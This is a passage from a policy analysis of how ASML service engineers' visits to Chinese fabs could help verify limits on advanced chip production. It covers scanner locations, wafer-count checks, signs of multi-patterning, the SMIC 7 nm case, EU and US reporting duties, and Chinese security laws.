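The same method works much less well for immersion scanners, which matter most to a cap on Chinese chip production. Hundreds of them are in China, where foreign officials cannot freely inspect them. ASML's claims about constant connection and control over transport concern EUV machines, and it has made no comparable public claim about immersion scanners. Its latest evidence of an immersion scanner's location may date from its last service visit, or from installation if it has not visited since. ASML would also have to agree to share this evidence with governments, and it guards its customers'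 information closely.

### Machines that nobody declared

Engineers are far better at confirming the location of known scanners than at finding undeclared ones, because each service visit starts with a customer's work order for a particular machine. The owner of an undeclared scanner has every reason not to request service, so no work order sends an engineer to it.

Some undeclared machines, such as the new immersion scanners from Shanghai Aishengna, would never have been in ASML's records. If a Chinese fab bought an older ASML scanner second-hand abroad, ASML may have stopped servicing it years ago, under a previous owner.

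Parts orders could reveal an undeclared ASML scanner. The laser in an immersion scanner uses up components at a rate that depends on how many pulses it fires, so Cymer can estimate how many parts ten scanners should need in a year. If a fab with ten declared scanners orders enough for 13, it may have three more somewhere. It may instead be running the ten unusually hard, or stockpiling parts before the next round of export controls. Cymer also can't count parts that a fab buys from dealers.

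A monitor can measure how many of the known scanners engineers have confirmed. If engineers have seen 274 of the 343 scanners on the monitor's list in the past six months, they have confirmed 80 percent of them. The monitor can't calculate a similar percentage for undeclared scanners, because nobody knows how many there are or how many buildings the engineers never entered. If an engineer reports seeing no undeclared scanners, that report covers only the rooms the engineer had to enter for the work.

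A resident team at a large fab is probably the most likely to discover an extra scanner. An engineer who walks along the same row of machines every night would notice one, even without being asked to look. But the fab issues the engineers' badges, so it could put the extra scanner in a building they can't enter.

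## What a service visit can reveal about how a scanner is used

An engineer who services an immersion scanner learns more about how heavily it has been used than about which chips it has made. To repair it, the engineer has to know how accurately it prints, but not whether the pattern is for a car's engine controller or an AI accelerator. The information an engineer might learn about the scanner's use falls into three groups: what the job requires, what is visible around the machine, and what the fab withholds.

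### What the job requires

Before replacing a part or installing a patch, the engineer checks the scanner's model, hardware options and software version. The engineer also needs to know the scanner's recent performance, such as overlay, focus and any lens drift, and how worn the laser and wafer stages are. Wear depends on use, so a scanner counts the wafers it exposes.

ASML can collect much of this information between visits. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, by the ASML engineer Gerhardt (2025), describes round-the-clock performance monitoring over a secure network that the company has used since 2005 and that supports all its machines. Staff can download data on a schedule or on demand, view a machine's screen remotely and send the machine authorised commands. Gerhardt does not mention wafer counts, but ASML uses the data to predict failures, which it could hardly do without knowing how much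 each machine has run.

Scanners produce plenty of data to work with. According to slides from ASML (2023), an EUV machine has about 1,500 sensors and produces about 4.5 terabytes of data a day. An immersion scanner presumably produces less.

This knowledge also has commercial value. In November 2026, ASML's chief executive spoke against ending DUV service in China. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a Chinese news report on the speech, adds that if service ended, ASML would lose its ongoing knowledge of how the delivered machines are running.

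### What an engineer sees in passing

Over several months, an ASML frontline engineer would notice whether the neighbouring scanners are running, whether the fab is preparing floor space for more, and whether it has bought many new etching machines.

The engineer might also see Chinese equipment being tested. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) says that Chinese fabs often place a domestic machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, to learn from the foreign machine's data and calibration.

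All of this is evidence about the fab's activity, and only indirectly about its products. Wafers travel between machines in closed pods. Seeing a wafer outside its pod would not help much either, because the finest features of both 28 nm and 7 nm chips are too small to see with visible light.

### What the fab withholds

A fab has good reason to hide its chip designs, its customers' names and its process recipes. The recipe for a scanner specifies which mask to load, how to arrange the fields on the wafer, how much light to use and from which angles. Someone with the recipes for every layer could probably work out what generation of chip the fab was making.

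Gerhardt lists confidentiality, encryption and access control among the network's key requirements. ASML staff can take over a machine's screen remotely only after an operator approves. These protections are general, and Gerhardt does not say which recipe data, if any, leave the fab.

The fab may have to reveal more when it needs help with a difficult process. In *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023), an interview with two chip analysts, Dylan Patel imagines a customer asking a toolmaker for help depositing a 36-nanometre copper line. He says TSMC's 7 nm process uses such lines and no 14 nm process does, so the request would reveal which process the customer was using.

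Patel's example concerns a deposition machine, which adds material to the wafer. The equivalent for a scanner would be a request to improve the overlay between two exposures of the same layer. A careful fab could describe the fault using a test pattern instead of a product, but it may not always do so when stopped production costs thousands of euros a minute.

### Why use is harder to confirm than location

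The same scanner can print 28 nm chips in the morning and 7 nm chips in the afternoon without any change to its hardware.

Export regulators have had the same difficulty. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), the US Commerce Department created a category in December 2024 for equipment that enables advanced production but also has legitimate ordinary uses, and decided that such equipment did not warrant a China-wide licence requirement. The House Select Committee on the CCP writes that Chinese firms bought large numbers of the NXT:1980i "purportedly" for fabs making older chips.

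Even the patterns a scanner prints can look ordinary when a fab is making advanced chips. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's latest 7 nm-class process. Its transistors have thin silicon fins about 32 nanometres apart. From this spacing, they infer that the scanner prints lines 128 nanometres apart and that deposition and etching then turn each line into four. The finest wires in a 28 nm chip are about 90 nanometres apart, so the fin layer of the 7 nm chip is easier to print than the wiring of the 28 nm one.

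An engineer could learn more from other layers. One of the chip's lower wiring layers has lines 38 nanometres apart, which Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC makes by doubling a printed pattern. The scanner would then print lines 76 nanometres apart, a half-pitch of 38 nanometres, which is about the finest an immersion machine can print. A 28 nm logic chip doesn't need lines this close together, so an engineer who saw the scanner set up to print them would have good evidence of a more advanced chip.

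### Signs of multi-patterning

An engineer is more likely to come across indirect signs of multi-patterning, and each of them has innocent causes.

| Sign | Why multi-patterning causes it | What else causes it |
|---|---|---|
| More exposures per finished wafer | The fab prints some layers several times | Repeated exposures after errors, test wafers, process development |
| Frequent requests for better overlay | One exposure must land in the gaps of another | Memory chips, a worn stage, matching a new scanner to older ones |
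| Light settings near the limit of the optics | Each printed pattern is as fine as the scanner can manage | Memory chips, tests of the scanner itself |
| Many etching and deposition machines per scanner | They multiply the printed lines | Memory chips with many stacked layers |
| Frequent mask changes | Each added exposure needs its own mask | Small orders from many customers |
| Wafers that return to the same scanner for several layers | Using one machine reduces overlay errors | Careful production of ordinary chips |

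Memory chips appear in three of the six rows because their makers also use multi-patterning. An engineer would know whether the fab makes memory, since that is seldom a secret. Several of these signs together would be hard to explain in a fab that claims to make only 28 nm logic chips, though process development could produce most of them.

The better overlay could also come from someone other than ASML. Doug O'Laughlin, the other analyst in Zhang and Schneider's interview, calls the difference between the NXT:1980i and the more tightly controlled NXT:2000i "essentially some overlay tools" and asks whether fabs could upgrade the older machine. An engineer who found an NXT:1980i with non-ASML sensors or stage parts, and unusually good overlay, would have reason to suspect multi-patterning, though the fab might have bought the parts just to keep an old machine running.

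Most immersion scanners in China probably aren't used to make advanced chips. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts current output at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. At 116 passes per wafer, that is at most 28 million passes a year, which about 20 scanners could handle at 60 percent of their maximum rate. China has received about 340 scanners, so a single ambiguous sign at a randomly chosen one likely has an ordinary explanation. If output reached the reported target of 100,000 wafers, the same calculation would give nearly 100 scanners.

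### Checking declared output against wafer counts

Wafer counts are the most useful evidence of use that an engineer is likely to get, because a monitor can compare them with what the fab declares. The comparison starts from the scanner's maximum. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, a scanner would make 2.4 million passes a year, where a pass is one trip of one wafer through the scanner. The American Enterprise Institute takes that speed from a 2015 ASML press release and gives a range of up to 330 wafers an hour, which would raise the maximum to 2.9 million. Actual yearly totals are lower than either maximum because scanners have to stop for maintenance and wait for wafers.

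Suppose a fab with six immersion scanners declares that it makes only 28 nm chips. An engineer reads the wafer counter on each machine at two service visits 26 weeks apart.

| Quantity over 26 weeks | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum passes on six scanners | 7.2 million | 275 wafers an hour |
| Declared output of finished wafers | 240,000 | Assumed |
| Immersion passes per 28 nm wafer | 15 | Assumed |
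| Passes that the declaration implies | 3.6 million | 240,000 × 15 |
| Increase in the six counters | 5.1 million | Assumed |
| Difference | 1.5 million | 5.1 million − 3.6 million |

The counters are well below the maximum, so comparing them with it would not raise suspicion, but the difference of 1.5 million passes might. If a 7 nm wafer needs 50 immersion passes (also an assumption), the fab could have used those passes to make 30,000 undeclared 7 nm wafers, or 5,000 a month.

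There are many other possible explanations:

- The fab exposed some layers again after finding errors. If it repeated 5 percent of the declared passes, that would account for 180,000.
- It ran test and development wafers, which it never counted as output.
- It scrapped wafers partway through production.
- Its 28 nm products need more than 15 immersion passes each.
- A dry scanner broke down, and the fab moved its coarser layers to the immersion machines.
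- Another fab sent wafers over for a few layers.
- An engineer misread a counter, or a repair changed its value.

The assumption about passes per wafer matters most. If the fab's products needed 21 passes on average instead of 15, nearly all of the difference would disappear. A monitor would therefore need to know the number of immersion layers in each declared product, which fabs withhold.

The figure for 7 nm wafers is also uncertain, because exposing each critical layer several times is only one way to multi-pattern. In the method Ahmad and Wagner describe, the scanner prints the lines once, and further exposures then cut them to shape. The total number of exposures depends on how many cuts each layer needs, so the 1.5 million passes could represent noticeably more or fewer than 30,000 wafers.

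A fab could also cheat without creating a difference between its counters and its declaration. If it made only 140,000 of the 240,000 wafers it declared, it would free up 1.5 million passes, enough for 30,000 wafers at 7 nm. The counters would then show the 3.6 million passes that the declaration implies. To catch this, someone would have to count the finished wafers or check how many blank wafers the fab bought, since it would have used 170,000 instead of 240,000.

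Breaking the count down by mask would be far more informative, because it would show how many different patterns the fab printed and how often it used each one, without revealing the patterns themselves. Scanners have to identify each mask before loading it, so the data should exist, but the fab would need to agree to release them.

### SMIC's 7 nm chips and what toolmakers knew

SMIC's 7 nm production is the best available test of whether toolmakers notice how fabs use their machines. The chips became public knowledge in July 2022, when TechInsights, a chip analysis company, wrote that SMIC was shipping them for bitcoin mining (Taipei Times, 2022). A person familiar with the matter confirmed this anonymously. Since late 2020 the US had barred unlicensed sales to SMIC of equipment for making chips of 10 nm and below, so suppliers had a strong reason to care what SMIC was making.

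In 2023 SMIC made a more complex 7 nm chip for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro smartphone. Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that SMIC had also processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips.

ASML, whose immersion machines are used for these chips, does not appear to have said publicly what its engineers saw at SMIC before July 2022. Developing a new process takes many months of experiments, and multi-patterning makes overlay much more important, so a resident engineer would have had a fair chance of noticing something. But the engineer could also have taken the extra work on overlay for an effort to improve SMIC's existing 14 nm process.

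In 2023, Schneider asked the two analysts whether toolmakers could fail to know how their machines were being used when their own people go into the fabs to fix them. Patel thought toolmakers should be able to tell, but said they might not know. O'Laughlin suggested that Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, might leave all its servicing in China to local staff, and said he did not know how much those staff discussed with colleagues elsewhere. Both men were reasoning from how servicing generally works, and neither cited an engineer or an internal record.

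The House Select Committee on the CCP had better access because ASML and four other large toolmakers gave it information. All five counted SMIC's Beijing company among their 30 largest customers in China between 2022 and 2024. The committee writes that the US required ASML to have a licence to export the NXT:1980i to certain advanced fabs, including SMIC South "and its 7 nm lines". ASML must therefore have at least known that American officials considered SMIC South an advanced fab.

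That knowledge could have come entirely from the officials. The committee examined sales and licences. It did not report what service engineers had observed or investigate whether any toolmaker had broken the law. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Applied Materials had shipped equipment to SMIC without the proper licences, but that inquiry concerned where the equipment went.

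A toolmaker could also have passed on in confidence what it knew. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) denies that the company ever offered to act on any government's behalf. The denial does not cover routinely answering a regulator's questions, so it leaves open whether ASML ever discussed SMIC's production with a regulator.

Toolmakers therefore had the opportunity to notice SMIC's 7 nm production, but the case doesn't show whether they did. The public learned of it from an outside analysis of a finished chip, after SMIC had started selling the chips.

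### Linked and neighbouring fabs

Some Chinese fabs that face US restrictions are next to fabs that do not. Patel and colleagues report that a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track, connects two of SMIC's fabs. One makes advanced chips and is on a US trade blacklist. The other could import equipment more freely because it claimed to run only older processes. Patel and colleagues treat the pair as effectively one fab and find it hard to believe that nothing passes between them, but they present no direct evidence of what the bridge carries.

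They also give two examples of neighbouring fabs with different owners. Pengjin, a start-up working on gallium nitride chips, was building across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced logic chips in Huawei's network. A Pensun fab was next to a SMIC fab in Shenzhen. Being close makes sharing easier but does not show that these companies shared equipment or wafers.

In December 2024 the US Commerce Department made a physical connection between fabs a warning sign for exporters. If one building makes advanced chips, an exporter must treat any building connected to it as part of the same facility unless the department advises otherwise, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The exporter does not have to find out what moves between the buildings. The rule would not apply to two unconnected fabs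 on opposite sides of a street.

An engineer in the unrestricted building could report that the bridge exists and that pods move along it, but not what is in them. The wafer counters there might show whether the advanced fab was sending wafers over for a few immersion layers, because the counts would rise while the building's own output stayed the same. A monitor could account for these transfers by adding up the counts and the declared output of both buildings, but if ASML serviced only one of them, half of the figures would be missing.

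Advanced and ordinary production can also share a single building. Citing people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huali, the contract chipmaking business of China's Hua Hong Group, was preparing a 7 nm process at Hua Hong Fab 6 in Shanghai. The company's website lists only 22 nm and 28 nm chips for that fab. Reuters could not determine which major equipment suppliers were involved, and ASML said it does not comment on questions about deliveries. Ahmad and Wagner later wrote that SMIC was licensing its 7 nm processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, so knowledge of how to use ordinary scanners for advanced chips is spreading beyond SMIC.

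Wafer counts would probably have missed the early work at Fab 6. If Huali processed 200 development wafers a month, with 50 immersion passes each, it would have made 60,000 passes over 26 weeks, less than 2 percent of the 3.6 million that the six-scanner fab in the example declared. Repeated exposures alone could hide that many. Huali planned to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 3,000 a month, the 26-week total would be 900,000 passes, a quarter of the example fab's declared use, which a monitor might well notice. Huali had begun its research in 2025, so the counts might not have shown anything unusual until a year or more later.

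## How an engineer's observation could reach a government or treaty body

Suppose an ASML engineer is repairing an immersion scanner in a Chinese fab that claims to make only 28 nm logic chips, and finds it set up to print lines 76 nanometres apart. A monitor would want to know about this sign of a more advanced chip, but the engineer works for ASML. The engineer would have to record the observation in a service report, which would then have to reach ASML's compliance staff, a government, and the verifying body, the organisation that would judge whether states keep the agreement. Someone could withhold the information at any step, usually without breaking any law.

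| Step | Who can stop it | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer writes it down | The engineer | The repair doesn't require it, and Chinese law makes it risky |
| Report leaves the fab and the country | The fab, or ASML's Chinese subsidiary | Control of the fab's data, Chinese data law |
| Compliance staff see it | Service managers | They read reports for technical faults |
| Company tells a government | Senior management | Confidentiality, and reporting is mostly optional |
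| Government tells a verifying body | Ministers | Secrecy, diplomacy, no duty to share |

### Inside the company

An engineer writes a service report to explain a fault and its repair. If the fault was a water leak, the engineer could leave the pattern out of the report and still be doing the job properly.

Colleagues then read the service report for technical reasons. Compliance staff, who make sure that shipments and services follow export rules, mostly start their checks with a customer's name, a part number and a destination. Toolmakers don't disclose whether anyone also searches service reports for signs of forbidden use.

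Some companies do part of the government's checking themselves. The Dutch foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur (2025), a current affairs programme on Dutch public television, that 41 companies held "global" licences for exports to China in October 2025. A global licence covers many shipments, and some name no recipients. When a licence names no recipients, the company vets its own customers under an internal compliance programme and is not allowed to supply military users. The ministry did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether ASML is one of them.

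The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency of the US Commerce Department, expects compliance staff to use their judgment. It tells firms to look for "red flags", which it describes as "abnormal circumstances in a transaction" that point to an inappropriate use, user or destination. The fine lines on the scanner would surely be a red flag, but someone in the compliance office would have to hear about them first.

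### What the toolmaker owes the fab

Service contracts for scanners are not public, but in this industry they normally come with a confidentiality agreement covering whatever the toolmaker's staff learn on site. Engineers accept similar terms in their employment contracts. Such agreements usually exempt information that the law requires a company to disclose.

It therefore matters whether a law *requires* ASML to report something or only *allows* it to. If the law requires a report, ASML can tell the customer that it had no choice, but if the law only allows one, ASML would be choosing to break its promise and could lose the customer and face a claim for damages.

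European trade secret law also protects people who reveal illegal activity in the public interest. That might help an ASML employee in Veldhoven, but it would do little for an engineer in Hefei, who works under Chinese law.

### The European duty to notify

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) governs trade in dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Its definition of "technical assistance" includes repair and maintenance, even by telephone. Under Article 8(2), a company that proposes to service items on the EU's common control list "shall notify the competent authority" if it "is aware that those items are intended, in their entirety or in part," for certain forbidden uses. Article 4(2) puts the same duty on exporters of unlisted dual-use items, which could include spare parts. The authority then decides whether the company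 needs a licence.

These are real duties to report, but they would rarely apply to what an engineer sees in a Chinese fab. The forbidden uses are:

- chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and missiles that can carry them
- military use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU illegally

Making more AI chips than a treaty allows is not on the list, and neither is making 7 nm chips for phones.

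The reporting duty does not cover even military use in China. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but it is only a political declaration. The regulation counts an embargo only if it rests on a formal decision or common position of the EU's Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. In November 2025 the Dutch foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur that exporters therefore need not report known or suspected military use in China, though they must still report signs of a link to weapons of mass destruction. The ministry added that companies often report military use anyway, but it did not say how much of this information comes from toolmakers.

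The regulation also exempts most routine servicing from the duty to notify. Article 8(3)(f) excludes "the minimum necessary for the installation, operation, maintenance (checking) or repair" of an item that has an export licence. An ordinary repair of a licensed scanner would be exempt, but an upgrade probably would not. Many older immersion scanners reached China before they needed a licence, so the exemption would not cover them. But Article 8(2) covers only items on the EU's common list, and the Netherlands first controlled immersion scanners through a national regulation, in 2023. Whether the duty applies to a particular model therefore depends on the current version of the EU list.

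The regulation defines a provider of technical assistance as someone who provides it from the EU, or who is resident or established in a member state. An engineer on the payroll of ASML's Chinese subsidiary appears to meet neither condition. The definition would cover a specialist who flies in from Veldhoven or helps by telephone from there.

The duty begins only when the company is "aware" of a forbidden use. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter has only grounds to suspect such a use. The Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia have done so, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The Netherlands appears to have no such rule for unlisted items.

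The Dutch authorities would probably learn more by requesting information than by waiting for a notification. Under Article 27, providers of technical assistance must keep records of what they serviced, when and in which country for at least five years, and produce them on request. Article 28 requires member states to empower their authorities "to gather information on any order or transaction involving dual-use items", which can include entering a provider's premises. A licence for technical assistance must also "clearly identify the end-user and the exact location of the end-user". These provisions would help an official confirm where a scanner was when ASML last serviced it, but they do not require anyone to record which lines it was printing.

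### The American ban on servicing

In the US, by contrast, BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement chapter of the export regulations, forbids anyone to sell, move, use "or otherwise service, in whole or in part," an item "with knowledge that a violation" of the rules "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. Anyone who wilfully breaks the regulations faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

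BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* restates the ban as applying to everyone, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". It covers only items subject to US export rules, but a scanner that ASML makes in the Netherlands can fall under those rules because of its American parts or technology. The Dutch government, whose rules ASML must also follow, told parliament in May 2026 that it does not favour laws that reach into other countries, and that the EU regulation is its leading legal framework.

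If ASML learned that a fab had obtained a scanner illegally, ASML would have to stop servicing the scanner but would not have to tell anyone why. BIS writes that a person who learns of someone else's violation "may notify" its enforcement office, and it states that this is not a reporting requirement. ASML could comply by cancelling the next appointment, and its engineers would then lose access to the scanner that a monitor would most want them to see.

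One American rule requires anyone who has made a statement to BIS to report in writing "any change of any material fact or intention". Suppose ASML had applied for a US licence and stated that the fab would make only 28 nm chips. If an engineer's report would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to realise that this was no longer true, ASML would have to correct its statement immediately. This duty depends on what the company has told BIS, so the government could extend it by asking for more detailed statements in licence applications. If ASML had stated the planned number of wafers and the type of chip, for example, it would have to report an engineer's routine observation that either had materially changed.

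A company also has reasons to report its own violations, because BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor when it sets penalties and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating one. But a disclosure counts as the firm's only if it has the "full knowledge and authorization of the firm's senior management". An engineer who wrote to BIS without that authorization would earn ASML no credit, and senior managers would still decide whether the company should disclose.

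These rules give a toolmaker a mild incentive to avoid learning about violations, because it loses the service revenue if it learns of one but can keep sending engineers if it never asks. US regulators try to prevent this through guidance that warns firms not to cut off information that reaches them in the ordinary course of business. That warning is hard to enforce when an engineer noticed something but did not write it down.

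### From a government to a verifying body

Once a government has the information, it can share it with its allies fairly easily. The European Union's regulation provides for member states to exchange data on "sensitive end-users" and suspicious buyers over a secure system. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, wrote in July 2026 that the Netherlands also regularly exchanged information about export controls with partner countries outside the EU, including the United States.

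No comparable route exists for a treaty body. The regulation provides for dialogue with other countries but not for reports to an international organisation, so a treaty body would depend on what governments chose to share. A government might withhold information to protect a source, to avoid a quarrel with China, or because it would embarrass one of the government's own companies.

Even if a government passed an engineer's observation to the treaty body, the body would struggle to use it. Beijing would see a tip from The Hague or Washington as an accusation from a rival, so the body would need the underlying service records to persuade anyone. But a record that gives the scanner's serial number and the date of the visit also identifies the engineer, because the fab knows who was on shift. Removing those details would protect the engineer but leave the body with a claim it could not check.

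A verifying body could instead ask the toolmakers directly. The House Select Committee on the CCP got its information from ASML and other toolmakers by sending them written questions. The Dutch government told parliament that it was up to ASML to decide whether to answer, so it evidently doesn't insist that foreign questions go through it. But the committee belongs to a country whose export rules can badly hurt ASML. A new treaty body would have no such power unless its members gave it some.

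### The offer ASML denies making

ASML may once have considered a much shorter route. Baazil and Koc (2025), who had both covered ASML for Bloomberg News, write in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world") that in 2023 the company offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China.

ASML could plausibly have offered information that year in the hope of keeping its access to the Chinese market. The Netherlands tightened its controls on DUV machines in September 2023, after an agreement with Washington and Tokyo, and partly revoked a licence for two models bound for China late in the year, as Gore-Langton recounts. Baazil and Koc devote a chapter to a broken gentlemen's agreement and the anger it caused in the White House. Their next chapter, "Een buitengewoon voorstel" ("An extraordinary proposal"), describes an America losing patience while ASML manoeuvres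 on several fronts.

In a response on 20 November 2025, ASML called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It also denied ever having knowingly broken an agreement with the Dutch, American or any other government. It said that it had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate, and that it reserved the right to take further action.

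Nobody outside the talks can settle the matter. Baazil and Koc spoke anonymously with more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved. They write that their important revelations always rest on several sources from more than one side. If they kept to that rule here, the story did not come from American officials alone. Readers cannot check this, however, and ASML did not cooperate with the book.

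The China specialist van der Lugt (2025) gives a reason for caution in *ASML deserved better*. She writes that Koc once told her privately, with another China expert present, that the US government had deliberately leaked him the information behind some of his ASML stories. This is her account of a private conversation, and it concerns earlier articles. Still, some American officials would have liked the public to believe that ASML was ready to trade its customers' secrets, and others may have misunderstood a vague remark in a meeting. ASML's denial also doesn't rule out such a remark. An executive who said that ASML's people could tell Washington more if they stayed in China might not have regarded this as an offer to act on America's behalf.

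If ASML did make the offer, that would show that its managers thought their staff's access to Chinese fabs was useful to Washington, but not that any engineer ever reported anything. Whether or not the story is true, it is now in print, and a Chinese security officer can read it before interviewing an ASML engineer.

### What ASML told Nieuwsuur

In the same month, ASML took nearly the opposite position in public. Nieuwsuur had found records of five ASML shipments in 2024 to Chinese customers that it believed had links to the defence industry. It sent ASML the details on 21 October 2025 and a long list of questions on 30 October. It asked whether ASML knew about these links, how it investigated its Chinese customers, and whether it mattered to the company what they made and for whom.

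ASML answered on 7 November in a letter that NOS (2025), the Dutch public broadcaster, later published with the rest of the correspondence. The company wrote that governments set export controls and that it follows them strictly. It said that suppliers such as ASML cannot judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should come under those controls, because national security is the responsibility of governments. It also said that the goods on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic parts that needed no licence, and that it could not comment on the customers "because we never share information about other companies or customers" (in translation).

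Nieuwsuur wrote back on 11 November that it regretted the unanswered questions. It also asked whether ASML felt responsible for deliveries that might strengthen China's military, given that Dutch intelligence services call China the greatest threat to the Netherlands' economic security. ASML replied three days later without mentioning responsibility. It repeated that the Dutch government decides what toolmakers may export, and that ASML ships only products that have a licence or don't need one.

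Nieuwsuur, which relied at least partly on Chinese trade data, broadcast its findings in December. According to Sterling (2025), in *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military*, ASML's customers included a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), an important supplier to the Chinese army; a quantum research academy in Shenzhen; and a subsidiary of SMIC. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* identifies the CETC customer as its 24th Research Institute in Chongqing, which says it houses China's only national laboratory for military chips. As with SMIC's 7 nm chips, outsiders made the discovery without any visible help from the toolmaker.

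van der Lugt thought the report reckless. It did not say which parts ASML had delivered or for which machines, and it relied on four anonymous experts for the claim that they were crucial. She also defended the company's main argument, that export policy is a task for governments and that blaming ASML lets politicians avoid their own part in it.

That argument is reasonable, but ASML's two statements are broader than its practice. Although ASML says it never shares information about customers, an application for an individual export licence must give the authorities complete information about the end user, and ASML also answered the House committee. It presumably meant that it does not share such information with journalists or the public. ASML also cannot leave all judgment to governments, because under US guidance it should look for red flags itself.

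For a monitor, the letters mainly show that under the present rules ASML will give a government what the law requires. The company does not want to investigate its customers or have them think that it does.

### Engineers in China

The observation also has to survive its first step, in which an engineer in China decides whether to write it down.

Most of ASML's engineers in China are probably Chinese. The company advertises service jobs in several Chinese cities, and US rules keep American citizens from doing some of the work. ASML does not appear to publish how many of its staff in China are local hires or how many service scanners. A local engineer has a family and a career in China, and cannot count on ASML or the Dutch government for protection.

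Several Chinese laws would make secret reporting dangerous:

- The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, covers more than state secrets. It also forbids people to obtain or illegally provide documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", a phrase it leaves undefined.
- Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, a person who illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and up to life in serious cases.
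- Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval.
- Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021), a Chinese company can sue anyone who carries out a foreign government's discriminatory measures against it. A toolmaker that refused service because of the American ban might face such a claim.

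An ordinary service report to Veldhoven is unlikely to break these laws, because the fab has agreed to it and both sides need it. The danger comes from sending the same facts to a foreign government. Where ASML keeps its records may also matter. If the only copy is on a server in Shanghai, the Chinese subsidiary would need Beijing's approval before giving it to Dutch customs officers. If Veldhoven has its own copy, Dutch officials can demand it under Dutch law, though the Chinese authorities might still punish the subsidiary or the engineer.

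Chinese police have treated ordinary commercial information as a security matter. In 2023 they raided the offices of Capvision, a consultancy that paid industry experts to speak with its clients, and state media accused it of helping foreign organisations obtain sensitive information. An engineer who described SMIC's production to an American official would be at far greater risk. Foreign engineers might also be at risk, since governments have tried visiting engineers as spies.

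Engineers may also have reasons to help the fab. Someone who knows ASML's machines would naturally look to Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers for their next job, and an engineer who embarrassed one of these companies would have trouble finding work at the others. China's National Intelligence Law (2017) obliges citizens and organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so the authorities could question an engineer about what ASML had asked for, or tell the engineer what to leave out.

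The best-known case of former ASML engineers working for a Chinese project is the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, which Reuters revealed in December 2025. According to Gilli and colleagues' summary of press reports, the engineers helped build it by reverse-engineering older machines and studying their components. Reuters reported that the recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, one of whom received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name.

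The case is only partly relevant to service engineers. Nothing in the reports suggests that the recruits learned the technology by servicing scanners in Chinese fabs, and ASML says its staff in China have no access to EUV technology. Most of its Chinese-born employees have presumably never taken part in such an effort. But the case shows that China was willing to pay well for ASML's knowledge and to hide the people who supplied it. A monitor that relied on individual engineers would have to assume that they might get similar offers.

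ASML has a strong interest in keeping its Chinese customers. China was its largest market in 2024, with 36 percent of sales (about €10 billion), according to Sterling. The company has played down trouble there before. Bloomberg's 2023 article *How ASML's big bet on China turned into headaches over data thefts* reports that ASML's lawyers told an American court that former employees stole its technology in "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". In public, ASML described the same people as rogue staff who wanted to enrich themselves. If the company was that cautious about a theft of its own technology, it would probably be reluctant to report a customer over an ambiguous scanner reading.

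### Reporting with everyone's knowledge

Most of these obstacles apply to *secret* or optional reporting. An agreement could instead create a duty that China, the fab and the engineer all knew about. States would write down in advance which facts a toolmaker has to report. For each visit, these might be:

- the scanner's serial number and location
- the date of the visit
- the reading on its wafer counter
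- any change in its hardware

The engineer would fill in the form in front of the customer. The customer would get a copy, and the toolmaker would send the form directly to the verifying body.

China could pass a law authorising the reports, which would provide the approval Article 36 requires and make it much harder to treat the engineer's form as espionage. Because reporting would be a legal requirement, the toolmaker could send the form without breaking its promise of confidentiality. ASML would also have less reason to fear losing sales if the same duty applied to Nikon, Canon and the new Chinese maker, because a fab could not avoid the form by changing suppliers.

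A compulsory form would remove from the reporting chain most of the people who can stop an observation today. If an engineer, a compliance officer, a senior manager and a minister each pass on half of what they receive, only one observation in 16 reaches the verifying body. With a compulsory form, nobody has to decide whether a fact is important enough to send, and a missing form is itself a reason to ask questions.

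However, the form would leave out the most revealing observations. China would be very unlikely to agree to let engineers report the patterns on a scanner or the light settings in its recipes, so an engineer could not report the lines 76 nanometres apart. The fab would also know what the engineer had to write down and could prepare for it, for instance by moving the secret work to scanners that it maintains itself. An engineer who depends on the customer's goodwill might still accept a false counter reading. Readings that the scanner signed and sent automatically would reduce that risk, provided the fab could not tamper with them.

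China might also suspect that engineers were telling Washington more than the form required, and it could cite an allegation in Baazil and Koc's book. The verifying body could ease that suspicion by showing China every report it received, but it could not prove that no others existed.

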